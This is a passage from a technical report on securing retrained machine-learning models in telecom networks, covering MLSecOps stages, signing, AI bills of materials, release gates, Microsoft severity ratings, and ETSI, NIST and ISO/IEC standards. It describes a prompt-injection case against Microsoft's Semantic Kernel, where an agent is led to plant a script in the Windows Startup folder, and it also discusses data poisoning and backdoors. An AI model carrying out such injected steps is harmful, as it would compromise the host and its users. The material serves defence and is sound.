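Retraining a model changes the product without changing its code. Software companies usually start their security checks when a developer submits new code. An operator that retrains a detector every month produces twelve new versions a year, and none of them triggers those checks unless the operator sets new data to trigger them too.

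Tests of a model are statistical. A function that rejects an invalid certificate once will normally reject it every time, but a detector with a 95% success rate is expected to miss some attacks. Language models can also respond differently to the same text. *AVISE* (2026), a framework for testing the security of AI systems, cites a finding that most security tests for language models treat each run as an isolated event, although the results need to be combined. If a hidden instruction works one time in twenty, a single test will miss it 95% of the time, and twenty tests will all miss it 36% of the time.

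Finally, developers often cannot patch a weakness in a model the way they would add a missing check to code, because no single parameter makes the model ignore a certain traffic pattern. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), which covers models that write code, describes backdoors as hard to find and even harder to remove, since nobody can check a model's parameters one by one. Retraining may remove a weakness, but it may also introduce a new one.

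### The reply that ordinary faults come first

Many security engineers would argue that most incidents still exploit ordinary software faults, so a company should spend its money on addressing those. Ericsson partly supports this view by making traditional controls the first layer of defence, and notes that they also stop some attacks specific to AI.

Rankiteo's *When prompts become shells* describes a flaw in Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's framework for building AI agents. An attacker could use prompt injection to make an agent write a malicious script inside an isolated environment. A second prompt could then make the agent copy the script into the Windows Startup folder of the host computer, where it would run at the next login. The copying function didn't check where it was writing. Microsoft added that check and removed the model's access to the function. This ordinary patch stopped the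 attack, even though the language model was as easy to mislead as before.

Old flaws in software libraries are another common weakness. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites research showing that projects built on language models often depend on software packages with known vulnerabilities. The intrusions by groups linked to Salt Typhoon also suggest that this weakness is common.

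This is good evidence that ordinary faults matter, but it doesn't show that they cause most incidents. The Semantic Kernel case is a vulnerability, not a recorded attack, and none of these sources counts incidents by cause. Such a count would also be biased, because an operator is far more likely to notice a stolen database than a poisoned detector that raises no alarm. The evidence therefore supports fixing ordinary faults first, but not stopping there. A code review could have caught the missing check in Semantic Kernel, but not false training data from hacked cameras.

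### Ericsson's MLSecOps design

MLOps automates the building, testing, deployment, monitoring and retraining of models, and MLSecOps adds security steps to it. Ericsson's *MLSecOps* (2024) sets out a design for telecom, which the company describes as a layer on top of existing security measures. The paper contains a vendor's recommendations, without results from products that followed them.

In planning, the first stage, the team sets a minimum level of security and then assesses the risks using sources such as MITRE ATLAS and Mauri and Damiani's STRIDE-AI. Ericsson's *AI product security* gives an example of what can go wrong when this work starts late. A team demonstrates a successful model, then learns in an assessment that it should not have used gender, region and age as inputs. Without them, the model performs far below what the team promised. A privacy assessment of each input before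 training would have prevented this.

| Stage | Artefact | Threat | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data engineering | Raw data and the datasets made from it | Malicious or altered data; leaks of personal data | Approval of sources; protection against changes; logged access; backups |
| Experimentation | Machine-learning code and candidate models | Insecure code; a fragile model; theft | A secure environment; traceable experiments; tests under attack |
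| Pipeline building | The automated training and inference pipelines | Software flaws; misuse that produces a corrupted model | Code review and security testing |
| Integration and delivery | Software packages and models on their way to the network | Vulnerable libraries; secrets left in packages; changes in transit | Isolated builds; library scans; signatures |
| Continuous training | New data, the retrained model and its logs | Tampered or injected data | Data checks; evaluation in a secure environment |
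| Serving | The deployed model and its inference pipeline | Evasion, model theft and privacy attacks | Access control; input checks; limits on requests |
| Monitoring | Records of inputs, outputs and performance | Attacks or changes that nobody notices | Dashboards; alarms; automated responses |

In data engineering, Ericsson recommends that an authorised person approve data from untrusted sources before the company acquires it, and again before it enters the MLOps environment. Approving data for anomaly detection is difficult because a strange record could be a genuine fault or an attack, so people who know the network need to review it. Ericsson also recommends vulnerability scans to identify poisoning threats. An ordinary scanner could find an unpatched database that lets an intruder change the data, but not several weeks of plausible false load reports.

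During experimentation, the training and test data should stay in chronological order. If a team shuffles a year of traffic and tests the model on a random fifth, parts of the same attack may end up in both the training and test data. The model will then perform better in the test than it would against next month's attacks. Ericsson also suggests including common data errors in training, and points out that the training scripts can be worth more to a thief than the model.

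Building the pipeline is the stage closest to the ordinary lifecycle. Static analysis examines code without running it, dynamic testing examines the running program, and fuzzing feeds it invalid input to see whether it crashes. Misuse tests simulate an attacker manipulating the input to produce a corrupted model. Ericsson also wants the automated pipeline to produce models that behave like those from the experiments when given the same inputs. A signed reference model allows this comparison, which could reveal that someone has altered the pipeline. Training usually involves some randomness, so the team must decide how much difference to accept.

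A model delivered separately as an update needs its own signature, but one built into a signed product may not. Ericsson wants the person responsible for security testing to sign each pipeline before deployment, which links the signature to a security test as well as to a file.

Continuous training differs most from ordinary practice, but Ericsson gives only a short list of precautions for it and no criterion for rejecting a retrained model. Ericsson's guide for developers has more practical advice. An attacker could skew a fault classifier or overload its pipeline by adding many copies of harmless-looking samples to the training data. The team should therefore check the amount of data and the share of each class before training. A sudden change in those shares may be natural but is worth investigating.

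Once a model is in service, limits on requests help most if customers can query it directly, but do little for a detector that receives a continuous stream of traffic data from the core network. Monitoring such a detector includes watching for drift, a gradual change in its data or performance. If the operator resets the baseline for normal traffic at every retraining, an attacker who changes the traffic slowly enough may never trigger an alert. Also comparing new data with a fixed older sample would make this attack harder.

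### Signing the whole bundle

A signature on a model file doesn't protect the other files the model needs to run, such as its configuration and the code that prepares its input. Suppose a detector raises an alarm when its score exceeds 0.8, and an intruder raises this threshold to 0.99. The model's signature is still valid, but the detector now misses most attacks.

*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that exploits this gap. It works against the common practice of signing only some files, such as the model's parameters, with a tool like the open-source Sigstore. Signing the entire bundle and checking it at the time of use would prevent the attack, but public model collections rarely do this because users expect to edit templates and configuration files. An operator has less need to edit these files freely, so it can treat each changed setting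 as a new release with its own signature.

Some model files can also run code when loaded. ModelScan, an open-source scanner, checks for this kind of attack. Both the scan and the signature are necessary because a trusted vendor could unknowingly sign a dangerous file.

A provenance record documents where a model and its data came from and what people did with them. SLSA, a framework for protecting software builds, includes a format for such records. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a release gate that admits a language model only if its developer supplies verifiable claims about its training and release. The gate also records each decision, so an auditor can later see why it admitted a model. A provenance record can show that a dataset went into a model, but not that the dataset was clean. If the dataset later turns out to be poisoned, the operator can use the records to find every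 model trained on it.

### Component lists for AI

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a product. When researchers find a flaw in a library, the operator can search its SBOMs for affected products. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) adds models, datasets, licences and known limitations. For a traffic detector, it might list the model version, the recordings used for training, the code that processes them and the libraries needed to run the detector.

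The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX 3.0, both now have fields for AI. *AIBoMGen* (2026) reports limited adoption, which it attributes to low awareness, immature tools, the work of keeping lists up to date, and confusion from competing formats. Its tool creates a signed list during training, with fingerprints of the data and details of the computing environment.

Many AI component lists contain little information about the AI. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated lists for 97,940 public models that each had more than 100 downloads on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. An OWASP tool gave the lists an average completeness score of 54 out of 100.

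| Part of the list | Average completeness |
|---|---|
| Required fields, such as the list's format and serial number | 100% |
| Name, version, licence and other basic facts | 82% |
| Links to code, data and documents | 68% |
| Information about the list and the model's purpose | 40% |
| Model documentation, such as training data, tests and limitations | 20% |

The average of 54 overstates the quality of the lists, because the required fields count for 20 of the 100 points and a generator can fill in a field such as the serial number without any information about the model. Only 39% of the lists named a dataset, and only 211 of the 97,940 had a meaningful description. An operator whose contract requires only "an AIBOM" could therefore receive a valid file that doesn't help it trace a poisoned dataset, so the contract should name the fields the operator needs.

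A telecom vendor should be able to do better than these public models, because it has its own training records. *AIGen* (2026) describes a tool that builds SPDX lists from MLOps records and uses a language model to write the descriptive parts. In an early trial on eight projects, the tool was accurate for structured fields such as settings, but less reliable for free text. An engineer should check any sentence about a model's limitations, because a plausible but false statement could be worse than an empty field.

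*Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) describes work to link these lists with VEX, a format in which a vendor states whether a known vulnerability affects its product. The link would let an operator keep a model when the vulnerability is in a library function that the model never uses.

### Returning to an earlier model

If a model turns out to be corrupted, Ericsson recommends that the operator restore a signed version known to be good. It also recommends version control to prevent an update from installing an old and possibly vulnerable model. These recommendations conflict unless the system can distinguish an authorised rollback from an attack that resends an old file with a valid signature. One solution is to accept an older version only with a new signed order that names it.

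The operator also needs a clean earlier version. Suppose poisoning begins in March, the operator retrains every month, and somebody discovers the attack in July. If the operator has kept only the last three models, all of them may be poisoned. It needs to keep some much older versions, along with the configuration and input code they ran with. It must also remove the poisoned data, or the next retraining will poison the model again.

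An old model won't recognise attacks that have appeared since its training. Until a clean replacement is ready, the operator may need fixed rules to detect those attacks.

### Microsoft's severity ratings

A company that receives a report of a flaw must decide how urgently to fix it. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) extended Microsoft's guidelines for this decision to nine threats to machine learning, including poisoning, model theft and altered inputs. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) introduced separate severity ratings for AI. Here are some of the Microsoft ratings:

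| Flaw | Condition | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection or altered input | The attacker can steal another user's data or perform privileged actions on their behalf, without the user doing anything | Critical |
| Prompt injection or altered input | The same, but the user has to do something, such as click a link | Important |
| Model theft | The model's design or parameters are confidential | Critical |
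| Reconstruction of training data | The data is confidential | Important |
| Membership inference | The data is confidential | Moderate |
| Any of the last three | The model or data is public | Low |

Microsoft treats a privacy attack as a vulnerability only if the attacker can reach a sufficient level of confidence or accuracy. It doesn't treat the extraction of a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to a language model, as a vulnerability.

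Under its related classification for online services, Microsoft always gives priority to flaws rated Important or Critical. In May 2026, it disclosed three Critical flaws in its Copilot assistants and fixed them on its own servers, so customers didn't have to do anything, according to PointGuard AI's *Three Copilot CVEs Land in One Patch Tuesday*. A vendor can't so easily fix a model that runs inside thousands of base stations.

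Microsoft's ratings don't fit every telecom risk. If a group of phones sends false measurements that make a model switch off a busy cell, the attacker steals no data and uses nobody else's access rights. The flaw therefore doesn't qualify as Critical or Important, even if the cell serves a hospital. Model theft can be Critical, while reconstructing subscribers' movements from a model is at most Important. That order may suit a company that sells models better than it suits subscribers. An operator could keep Microsoft's categories but also rate flaws by loss of service, giving the highest rating to any flaw that lets an outsider block emergency calls.

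Jailbreaks may get a shared severity scale. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) reports that Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

### A release gate for a retrained detector

A release gate is a set of checks that a new version must pass before it goes into service. In a hypothetical example, an operator tests its attack detector on 200 recorded attacks, five each of 40 types, and the gate requires the detector to catch at least 93% of the attacks.

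| | Old model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| All attacks | 190 of 200 (95%) | 187 of 200 (93.5%) |
| Rhythmic bursts from cameras | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| All other types | 185 of 195 | 187 of 195 |

The retrained model passes, although it can no longer detect one type of attack. It is slightly better at detecting everything else, which hides most of the loss. A drop of three detections in 200 could easily be chance, so a team that sees only the total has little reason to look closer.

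The result for the camera attacks is different. If the retrained model still had a 95% chance of catching each one, it would miss all five with probability 0.05⁵, or about one in three million, assuming the five recordings are independent. Five recordings of the same attack would be weaker evidence, but still enough reason to stop and investigate.

The operator therefore needs a minimum for each type, but a gate that allowed no misses in any type would reject almost every model. A gate that requires at least three successes out of five in each type would wrongly stop a model with a uniform 95% success rate only about 4.5% of the time. That rate seems acceptable for a monthly release.

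A fuller gate might give these results:

| Check | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Valid signature and complete component list | Both in order | Pass |
| No malicious code in the model file | None found | Pass |
| At least 93% of all attacks caught | 93.5% | Pass |
| No more than 2 percentage points below the old model | 1.5 points below | Pass |
| At least three of five caught in every type | None of the five camera attacks | Stop |
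| No group of attacks that only the old model catches | All five camera attacks | Stop |
| No sudden rise in one device group's share of the training data | Cameras' share up from 2% to 12% | Hold for review |

Of these checks, only the last could also catch poisoning that uses a pattern missing from the recordings. The gate should measure false alarms on normal traffic too, because a detector that flagged everything would catch all 200 attacks.

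The gate doesn't need to establish whether an attacker caused the result, because the old model should stay in service while the team investigates either way. The cause could be innocent if, for example, the operator trains on the last twelve months of data and the only examples of camera attacks are now thirteen months old. If the retrained model is urgently needed for new attacks, the operator could run both models and raise an alarm when either one does. Together they would catch at least 192 of the 200, but probably with more false alarms.

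The team needs to retest the model on new recordings of the same type, because a model trained on the five missed recordings could pass the same test by memorising them. Five new recordings would be too few, since a model that catches only 55% of such attacks would still catch all five about one time in twenty. To show with 95% confidence that the model catches at least 90%, the team would need 29 independent recordings without a miss.

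People can also weaken the gate by lowering a minimum or deleting difficult recordings from the test data. The limits and test data should therefore be under version control, and a second person should approve any change to them. If the product has a security certificate, a retrained model that passes the gate may still need recertification.

### How far companies use these steps

ETSI's EN 304 223 and NIST's development framework also assign security tasks to stages of the lifecycle, but a standard is poor evidence of what developers do. Recent studies of practitioners are mostly small or come from companies that sell security products.

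*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 professionals. Those with education or work experience in security were more likely to worry about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning showed no clear link with concern. This fits Ericsson's advice to put a security expert in the team, but the evidence is fragile because, in such a small sample, one different answer could have changed the finding. The p-values were 0.035 for security work and 0.056 for machine-learning work, on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

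*Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) reports on interviews with 15 people from industry, some of whom felt that security wasn't keeping up with the technology. Even someone who visits a supplier's data centre and examines its systems has to take much of its security on trust, and so can't give their own customers a firm assurance. An operator that buys models would recognise this problem. Three interviewees thought that existing security measures could make at least part of their AI technically robust.

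Visible safeguards can also affect how safe people feel. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) asked practitioners how comfortable they were with four short programs that load a shared model. Their answers depended significantly on whether the program appeared to have security mechanisms. A developer who sees a reassuring label may skip a scan that would have found malicious code.

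Larger surveys suggest that companies are more confident that they can trace their software and models than they can prove. In a survey commissioned by the software company JFrog (2026), 59% reported full visibility of where their software came from, but 48% needed a week or more to produce evidence for an audit. *AI Trust Pulse*, from DigiCert, which sells digital certificates, found that 53% said they could fully trace an AI decision to the model and source data behind it. DigiCert's *State of Software Supply Chain Security* (2026) found that only 13% of organisations fully automate the signing of ordinary code. The share that does so for models retrained every week is probably not much higher.

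Data from actual systems is less encouraging than these answers. The vendor report *2026 State of Agentic AI Adoption* (2026) found only 0.46 tracked datasets per model. The figures can't be compared directly because the groups differ, but a decision is hard to trace to its source data without a record of the dataset.

A summary of the *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/26* (2026) also reports that only 24% of the UK businesses to which the question applied had measures to manage the security risks of AI. By comparison, the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* found that 81% of businesses had up-to-date malware protection and 47% used two-factor authentication.

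These figures combine many industries, so telecom vendors may do better or worse. An operator can assess its own vendor by asking for the training data record, test results and signature of one model already in service, and by noting how long the vendor takes to provide them.

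## Lifecycle standards from ETSI, NIST and ISO/IEC

A lifecycle standard gives operators and vendors the same list of tasks, so an operator can compare different vendors' answers to its questions. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European Standard numbered EN 304 223, contains such a list. It covers AI systems in every industry, so a telecom company has to work out which duties apply to each of its suppliers.

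### From joint guidelines to a European Standard

The text derives from *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in November 2023 with agencies from 17 other countries. The guidelines cover design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. They describe good practice in sentences that begin with "you", and don't separate requirements from recommendations. Most of the responsibility falls on the provider of an AI system, because users rarely see enough of the system to judge its risks.

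In January 2025, the UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) turned this advice into thirteen principles, using "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. It added a phase for the end of a system's life and divided the duties among several roles. In a consultation the year before, 80% of respondents had endorsed the plan, and support for individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. These figures are not evidence that the code prevents attacks, since they measure only respondents' support.

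The UK government announced in its *AI cyber security code of practice* (2025) that it would submit the code to ETSI as the basis for a global standard. ETSI published it as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025, and adopted the European Standard on 8 December after a three-month approval procedure. The deadline for national adoption was 30 September 2026.

Most provisions in the code and the standard are nearly identical, but one change matters for telecom. The code defines a System Operator as a company that deploys an AI system, and ETSI added companies responsible for its "ongoing maintenance". A contractor that maintains an operator's models can therefore have duties under the standard even if another company deployed them.

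### Phases, roles and verbs

The standard's thirteen principles contain 72 numbered provisions. Of these, 49 include at least one "shall", and the other 23 contain only recommendations.

| Phase | Principles | Provisions | With "shall" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Awareness of threats; 2. Design for security; 3. Threats and risks; 4. Human responsibility | 26 | 18 |
| Secure development | 5. Assets; 6. Infrastructure; 7. Supply chain; 8. Documentation; 9. Testing | 31 | 22 |
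| Secure deployment | 10. Communication with users | 5 | 4 |
| Secure maintenance | 11. Updates; 12. Monitoring | 8 | 3 |
| Secure end of life | 13. Disposal of data and models | 2 | 2 |

The maintenance phase has the smallest share of requirements, although a model that an operator retrains every month changes mostly in this phase.

ETSI defines five roles, and one company can hold several. Developers create or adapt a model or system. System Operators deploy or maintain it. Data Custodians control who may use the data and protect its integrity. End-users use the system, and Affected Entities are people and technologies the system affects less directly.

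### What the provisions require

ETSI requires Developers and System Operators to "analyse threats and manage security risks to their systems", but only recommends covering AI-specific attacks such as data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference. A vendor could therefore leave out poisoning and still argue that it meets the requirement. The examples also suit a chatbot better than a base station, for which Kumar rejected membership inference. They don't include evasion, but another provision requires systems to withstand "adversarial AI attacks". ETSI doesn't say how to measure this, so testers face the same problem as with the O-RAN ALLIANCE's "robust" models.

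ETSI's glossary places threat modelling in the design and development phases, but the provisions require a company to address the risks whenever it introduces or changes a setting, such as a detector's alarm threshold, at any stage.

The provisions on assets require an inventory, version control and a disaster recovery plan that covers attacks on AI, but only recommend being able to restore a known good state. Companies must also check and clean data, and do so again when they revise a model in response to feedback or continuous learning. This is probably the most useful requirement in the standard for a telecom model, because it applies to the data behind each retraining.

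The rules on documenting data fit telecom less well. Developers must record where they got public training data and how they used it, so that they can later tell whether a known poisoning attack affected them. An operator's phone measurements aren't public, so this duty doesn't apply to them. A general requirement to keep an audit trail of datasets still applies, but it doesn't specify what to record about each measurement.

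Supply-chain provisions require System Operators to justify in writing any use of a poorly documented or poorly secured model, and to add mitigating controls. Companies must also rerun evaluations on released models they intend to use. Developers must publish cryptographic hashes of the components they pass on. Unlike a signature, a hash gives no protection if an intruder can replace both the model and the hash beside it.

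Developers have to test a model before release, and System Operators have to test it before deployment "with support from Developers". But ETSI only recommends that Developers share their findings. It also recommends treating "major" updates as new versions that need new security tests, without defining "major". Weekly retraining on slightly different data might never count as major, even though many small changes can add up to a large one.

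ETSI requires System Operators to log what the system and its users do, but only recommends checking the logs for signs of drift or poisoning, so an operator can meet the requirement without doing so.

At retirement, the Developer or System Operator must involve the Data Custodian and securely delete the applicable data and configuration details. Similar duties apply when a company transfers a model or its training data to someone else.

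### The companion guides

Three companion documents help with these gaps. TR 104 128 is an implementation guide with worked cases. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) lists several of them, including a hospital's chatbot, a law firm's language model and a software company's fraud detector. The fraud detector is the closest to a network function because it also looks for suspicious patterns in a stream of records, but it has more time for each decision and its errors don't drop calls.

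TS 104 216 explains how to assess whether a system conforms to the standard. An operator and its vendor should agree to use it, since otherwise each could apply its own test to a phrase like "withstand adversarial AI attacks". A third document, TR 104 159, was still in preparation when ETSI (2026) announced the standard in January. It applies the principles to generative AI, covering topics such as deepfakes, misinformation and copyright, so it will be of little help with a handover model.

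### NIST's framework and its AI profile

NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) covers software of any kind. Its practices fall into four groups: preparing the organisation, protecting software, producing well-secured software, and responding to vulnerabilities. Each practice consists of tasks, and each company chooses the tasks that fit its risks.

Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, adapted version 1.1 of the framework to AI. The result is SP 800-218A, a profile that companies use together with the framework. It gives each task a priority and separates recommendations from matters that a company should merely consider. It also adds six tasks that the framework lacked:

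- monitor how software behaves in the development environment
- protect training and test data
- protect a model's weights (its learned parameters) and configuration
- analyse data for poisoning and tampering before use
- track where the data came from, and record when nobody knows
- include adversarial samples in training and testing

The profile is stricter than ETSI's standard on retesting. Booth and colleagues recommend retesting whenever a company retrains a model or adds a data source, even if the change isn't "major". They also recommend criteria for when to stop using a model and when to return to an earlier one. None of this is mandatory, but a buyer can make it binding by copying it into a contract and changing "should" to "shall".

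NIST wrote the profile to comply with a 2023 executive order. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but NIST still plans to draw on the profile in newer work.

NIST is also revising the framework itself. It issued a draft of *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* in December 2025 (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) and planned to publish the final text on 31 March 2026. The draft adds a practice for continuous improvement and one for reliable updates. Under the second, customers should preferably control any update to their software. For an operator, this could mean refusing a new handover model on the day of a football final. The AI profile still builds on version 1.1, so a contract that cites both should give the version numbers.

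### What carries over to a small model in a base station

Booth and colleagues wrote for developers of generative AI and dual-use foundation models, large general-purpose models that could also help cause serious harm. A model that forecasts the load on a cell is neither of these, and it might have a few thousand parameters and take minutes to train.

The advice on data applies almost unchanged to small models, because false measurements can poison them too. The vendor can record which base station supplied each measurement, when, and with which software version. The advice on signatures, threat modelling and retesting also applies almost unchanged.

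Advice on prompts and reward models (which score a language model's answers during training) doesn't apply. The recommendation to allow only indirect access to weights is harder to follow, because a base station needs the weights on site to decide in milliseconds, whereas a company can keep a large model on its own servers and answer queries from there. The vendor can encrypt the weights and restrict access to the memory that holds them, but it should assume that someone may eventually copy them.

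Booth and colleagues advise companies to consider the time and expense of rebuilding a model when they plan their response to a flaw. For a small model, distributing the replacement to thousands of sites may take longer than training it. They also suggest that companies be ready to continue "through other means". A rule-based fallback on each base station, for example, would let the operator stop using the model at once.

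Scale affects human review too. Suppose 5,000 base stations each retrain their own model every week. That produces 260,000 models a year, and reviewing each for ten minutes would take about 25 full-time staff. The operator would have to automate the tests and send only unusual results to people. If the base stations shared one model, a person could easily review all 52 versions produced each year.

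The profile's largest gap is that it excludes deployment and operation. A vendor could follow every recommendation and deliver a sound model, and a subscriber's phone could still send it misleading data the next day. ETSI's standard, the joint guidelines or the operator's own rules have to cover that part. The joint guidelines recommend that the provider restrict any actions an AI component triggers, if necessary with fail-safes that don't use AI, such as a fixed rule that keeps a cell on when its neighbours are full.

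### NIST's unfinished profile and overlays

NIST is working on two further documents that cover AI systems in use. Its *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is a preliminary draft that follows the outcomes in NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework 2.0. It covers the security of AI systems, as well as attacks and defences that use AI. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* quotes one of its examples, power grids that use AI to balance loads, which are much closer to mobile networks than chatbots are. NIST planned a fuller public draft for 2026. After NIST held three online working sessions in April and May, its *Cyber AI Profile* page listed the status as "Reviewing Comments".

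The second project adapts SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adjusts them for one kind of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS)* lists five uses: generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and AI development. The overlay for predictive models should fit a base station best, but NIST (2026) has so far published only an annotated outline of it.

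Readers may have trouble finding either document because the same work appears under two names. An executive order of 29 September 2026 requires US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST renamed the overlay project accordingly in October but left earlier documents unchanged. Despite the new name, the controls also apply to less capable systems, and a load forecaster still belongs under predictive models.

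### Management system, process and product

The ISO/IEC standards differ from these documents in what an assessor examines.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management-system standard. It requires a company to set a policy for AI, assess risks and impacts, assign responsibilities, audit itself and fix the problems it finds. An independent body can certify that the company has such a system, but the auditor doesn't test the company's models by attacking them.

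ISO/IEC 5338 is a process standard for the life cycle of AI systems. It adds AI-specific processes, such as data engineering and continuous validation, to the general processes of software and systems engineering. The joint guidelines listed it as under review in November 2023, and ISO published it a month later. It helps a company organise its work but does not specify how many attacks a detector must catch.

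ISO/IEC 27090 gives guidance on security threats to AI systems. It was still a draft in 2025, so anyone citing it in a tender should name the edition and confirm its status with ISO.

A product requirement, by contrast, can be tested in the delivered system. One for the switch-off model might read, "The rApp shall reject load reports without a valid signature." A vendor could hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, follow every process in ISO/IEC 5338 and still fail this test. It could also pass by luck, with no process to ensure that the next version passes.

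EN 304 223 falls between these types. Its title refers to requirements for models and systems, but most of its provisions apply to what companies do. An assessor therefore has to examine the companies' work as well as the product, and a vendor can't meet the provisions for System Operators on its customer's behalf. An operator should ask any vendor that claims conformity which role the claim covers.

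### One xApp and three companies

Suppose a company with five employees develops an xApp that steers phones between cells. An operator runs it on a near-real-time RIC from a much larger vendor. The operator gives the developer six months of its network measurements for training the model.

| Party | Role under EN 304 223 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| xApp company | Developer | It creates the model |
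| Operator | System Operator and Data Custodian | It deploys the xApp and controls the data |
| RIC vendor | Unclear | It supplies the platform but not the model |
| Operator's engineers | End-users | They use the xApp in their work |
| Subscribers | Unclear | The xApp affects them directly, but they don't knowingly use it |

The operator is also a Developer if it retrains the model itself, because ETSI's definition includes adapting a model. The RIC vendor is a System Operator if it has a contract to install or maintain xApps. If it only sells software, it may have no role, unless the parties count the RIC as part of the AI system. Yet the vendor builds the controls that determine which data each xApp can read or change.

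ETSI requires Developers and System Operators to grant an AI system only the permissions it needs. An update to the RIC could let every xApp write to the shared database of measurements, even though the xApp company has changed nothing and the update looks routine to the operator. Another xApp could then alter the steering model's input, as in the attack that Gajjar and colleagues tested. The operator would have to reassess the threats if it knew about the new permission, but no provision clearly requires the RIC vendor to report it.

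Some checks on the training data can also be missed by both companies. ETSI limits each company's duty according to its access to the data. To protect subscribers, the operator might remove phone identities before it sends the measurements. The developer then can't tell whether 500 strange reports came from 500 phones or from one. The operator can tell, but may not know which kinds of report influence the model most. The operator could instead replace each identity with a random code valid only in this dataset. The developer could then group reports by phone, although the codes would still let someone follow a phone's movements within the data.

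Continuous learning also makes it harder to meet ETSI's requirement that non-public training data be present only in training and development environments. If the xApp learns on the live controller, the same database serves both training and operation. The parties then have to separate the two uses or agree that part of the controller is a training environment and limit access to it accordingly.

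Responsibility for testing a retrained model can be unclear. If the xApp company supplies a retraining tool and the operator runs it, each could regard the other as the Developer of the new version. The operator has the current data and the xApp company has the expertise, so neither can easily test the model alone.

Maintenance of the xApp depends on the small company staying in business. Developers have to provide security updates "where possible" and have contingency plans for when they can't, but a bankrupt developer can do neither. An operator that needs the xApp could have a third party hold the source code, training records and signing arrangements, and release them if the developer closes. Without this, the operator needs another way to steer phones.

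When the operator retires the xApp, it deletes the app and its settings, but the developer may still have the six months of measurements and may have used them to improve a model it sells to other operators. ETSI's deletion duty begins when a Developer or System Operator decommissions a model or system, so the developer could argue that the duty has not begun because its model is still in service elsewhere. The operator should therefore settle at the start whether the developer may reuse the data or anything learned from it.

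ETSI's definitions also leave the status of subscribers unclear. System Operators must tell End-users how their data is used, accessed and stored, and End-users include consumers who use an AI system "for any purpose". A subscriber whose phone the xApp steers might count as an End-user, but has no contact with the xApp. The definition of Affected Entities refers to people who are "not directly affected", which doesn't describe a subscriber whose call drops. An operator can give subscribers the information without settling which definition applies, and privacy law may require it to do so anyway.

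Booth and colleagues suggest an agreement that names the party responsible for each task and states how that party will prove it has done the work. For this xApp, the agreement could include these terms:

- The RIC vendor announces any change to permissions 30 days in advance and supplies a record of each xApp's access.
- The operator checks the measurements for unusual groups of phones before each training run.
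- The xApp company tests every retrained model, and the operator repeats an agreed part of the test before deployment.
- The operator can switch the xApp off at any time without approval from either supplier.
- The xApp company deletes its copy of the data within 60 days of the contract's end and confirms this in writing.

The five-person company also has to meet the same requirements as a large vendor, including security training, separate development environments, a vulnerability disclosure policy, and plans for incidents and recovery. ETSI allows proportionate protection for confidential data and weights but makes no general exception for small companies. An operator that wants small developers in its open RAN could provide a secure training environment for them to share. This would also keep the measurements on the operator's systems and make deletion easier to verify.

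### The documents side by side

The table leaves out NIST's unfinished profile and overlays, and ISO/IEC 27090.

| | EN 304 223 | Joint guidelines | SP 800-218A | ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO/IEC 5338 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Requirements and recommendations, mostly for companies | Guidance for providers | Recommendations with priorities | Management system | Life-cycle processes |
| Threat modelling | Requires threat analysis; recommends covering AI attacks | Assess AI-specific threats and document decisions | High priority; includes poisoning and theft of weights | Risk assessment by a method the company chooses | Part of risk management |
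| Data | Requires checks, repeated when the model changes | Check and clean data; document sources | Analyse for poisoning before use; track origin | Controls for data quality and origin | A data engineering process |
| Model integrity | Requires hashes for components passed to others | Share hashes or signatures after training | Hashes or signatures; signatures for changes | Left to the company's choice of controls | Part of configuration management |
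| Testing | Requires tests before release and deployment | Security evaluation before release | Retest after retraining or a new data source | The company defines its tests | Verification and continuous validation |
| Retirement | Requires secure deletion | Mentions plans for decommissioning | Criteria for ending use, but no disposal step | Left to the company's own plans | A disposal process |

A company that follows both ETSI and NIST has to reconcile deletion with archiving. Booth and colleagues recommend keeping the files and training records for each release, and suggest storing the training data too, because investigators may need them to find the cause of a flaw. But ETSI requires deletion when the system is retired. The xApp contract could allow a sealed archive for a fixed period after retirement, long enough to investigate a late report of poisoning, and then require every party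 to delete its copy. Privacy law may require subscriber data to be deleted sooner.

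## Product assurance and legal duties

Assurance is evidence that somebody has met a requirement. For the requirement "The NWDAF shall refuse a request without a valid token", assurance would be a laboratory's record that it sent such a request to a named version of the product and the product refused it. A vendor's claim to meet the requirement is not assurance without such evidence. A buyer needs to know who collected the evidence, how, and which version they examined. The version matters especially with machine learning, because a model can change every week.

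### The two parts of NESAS

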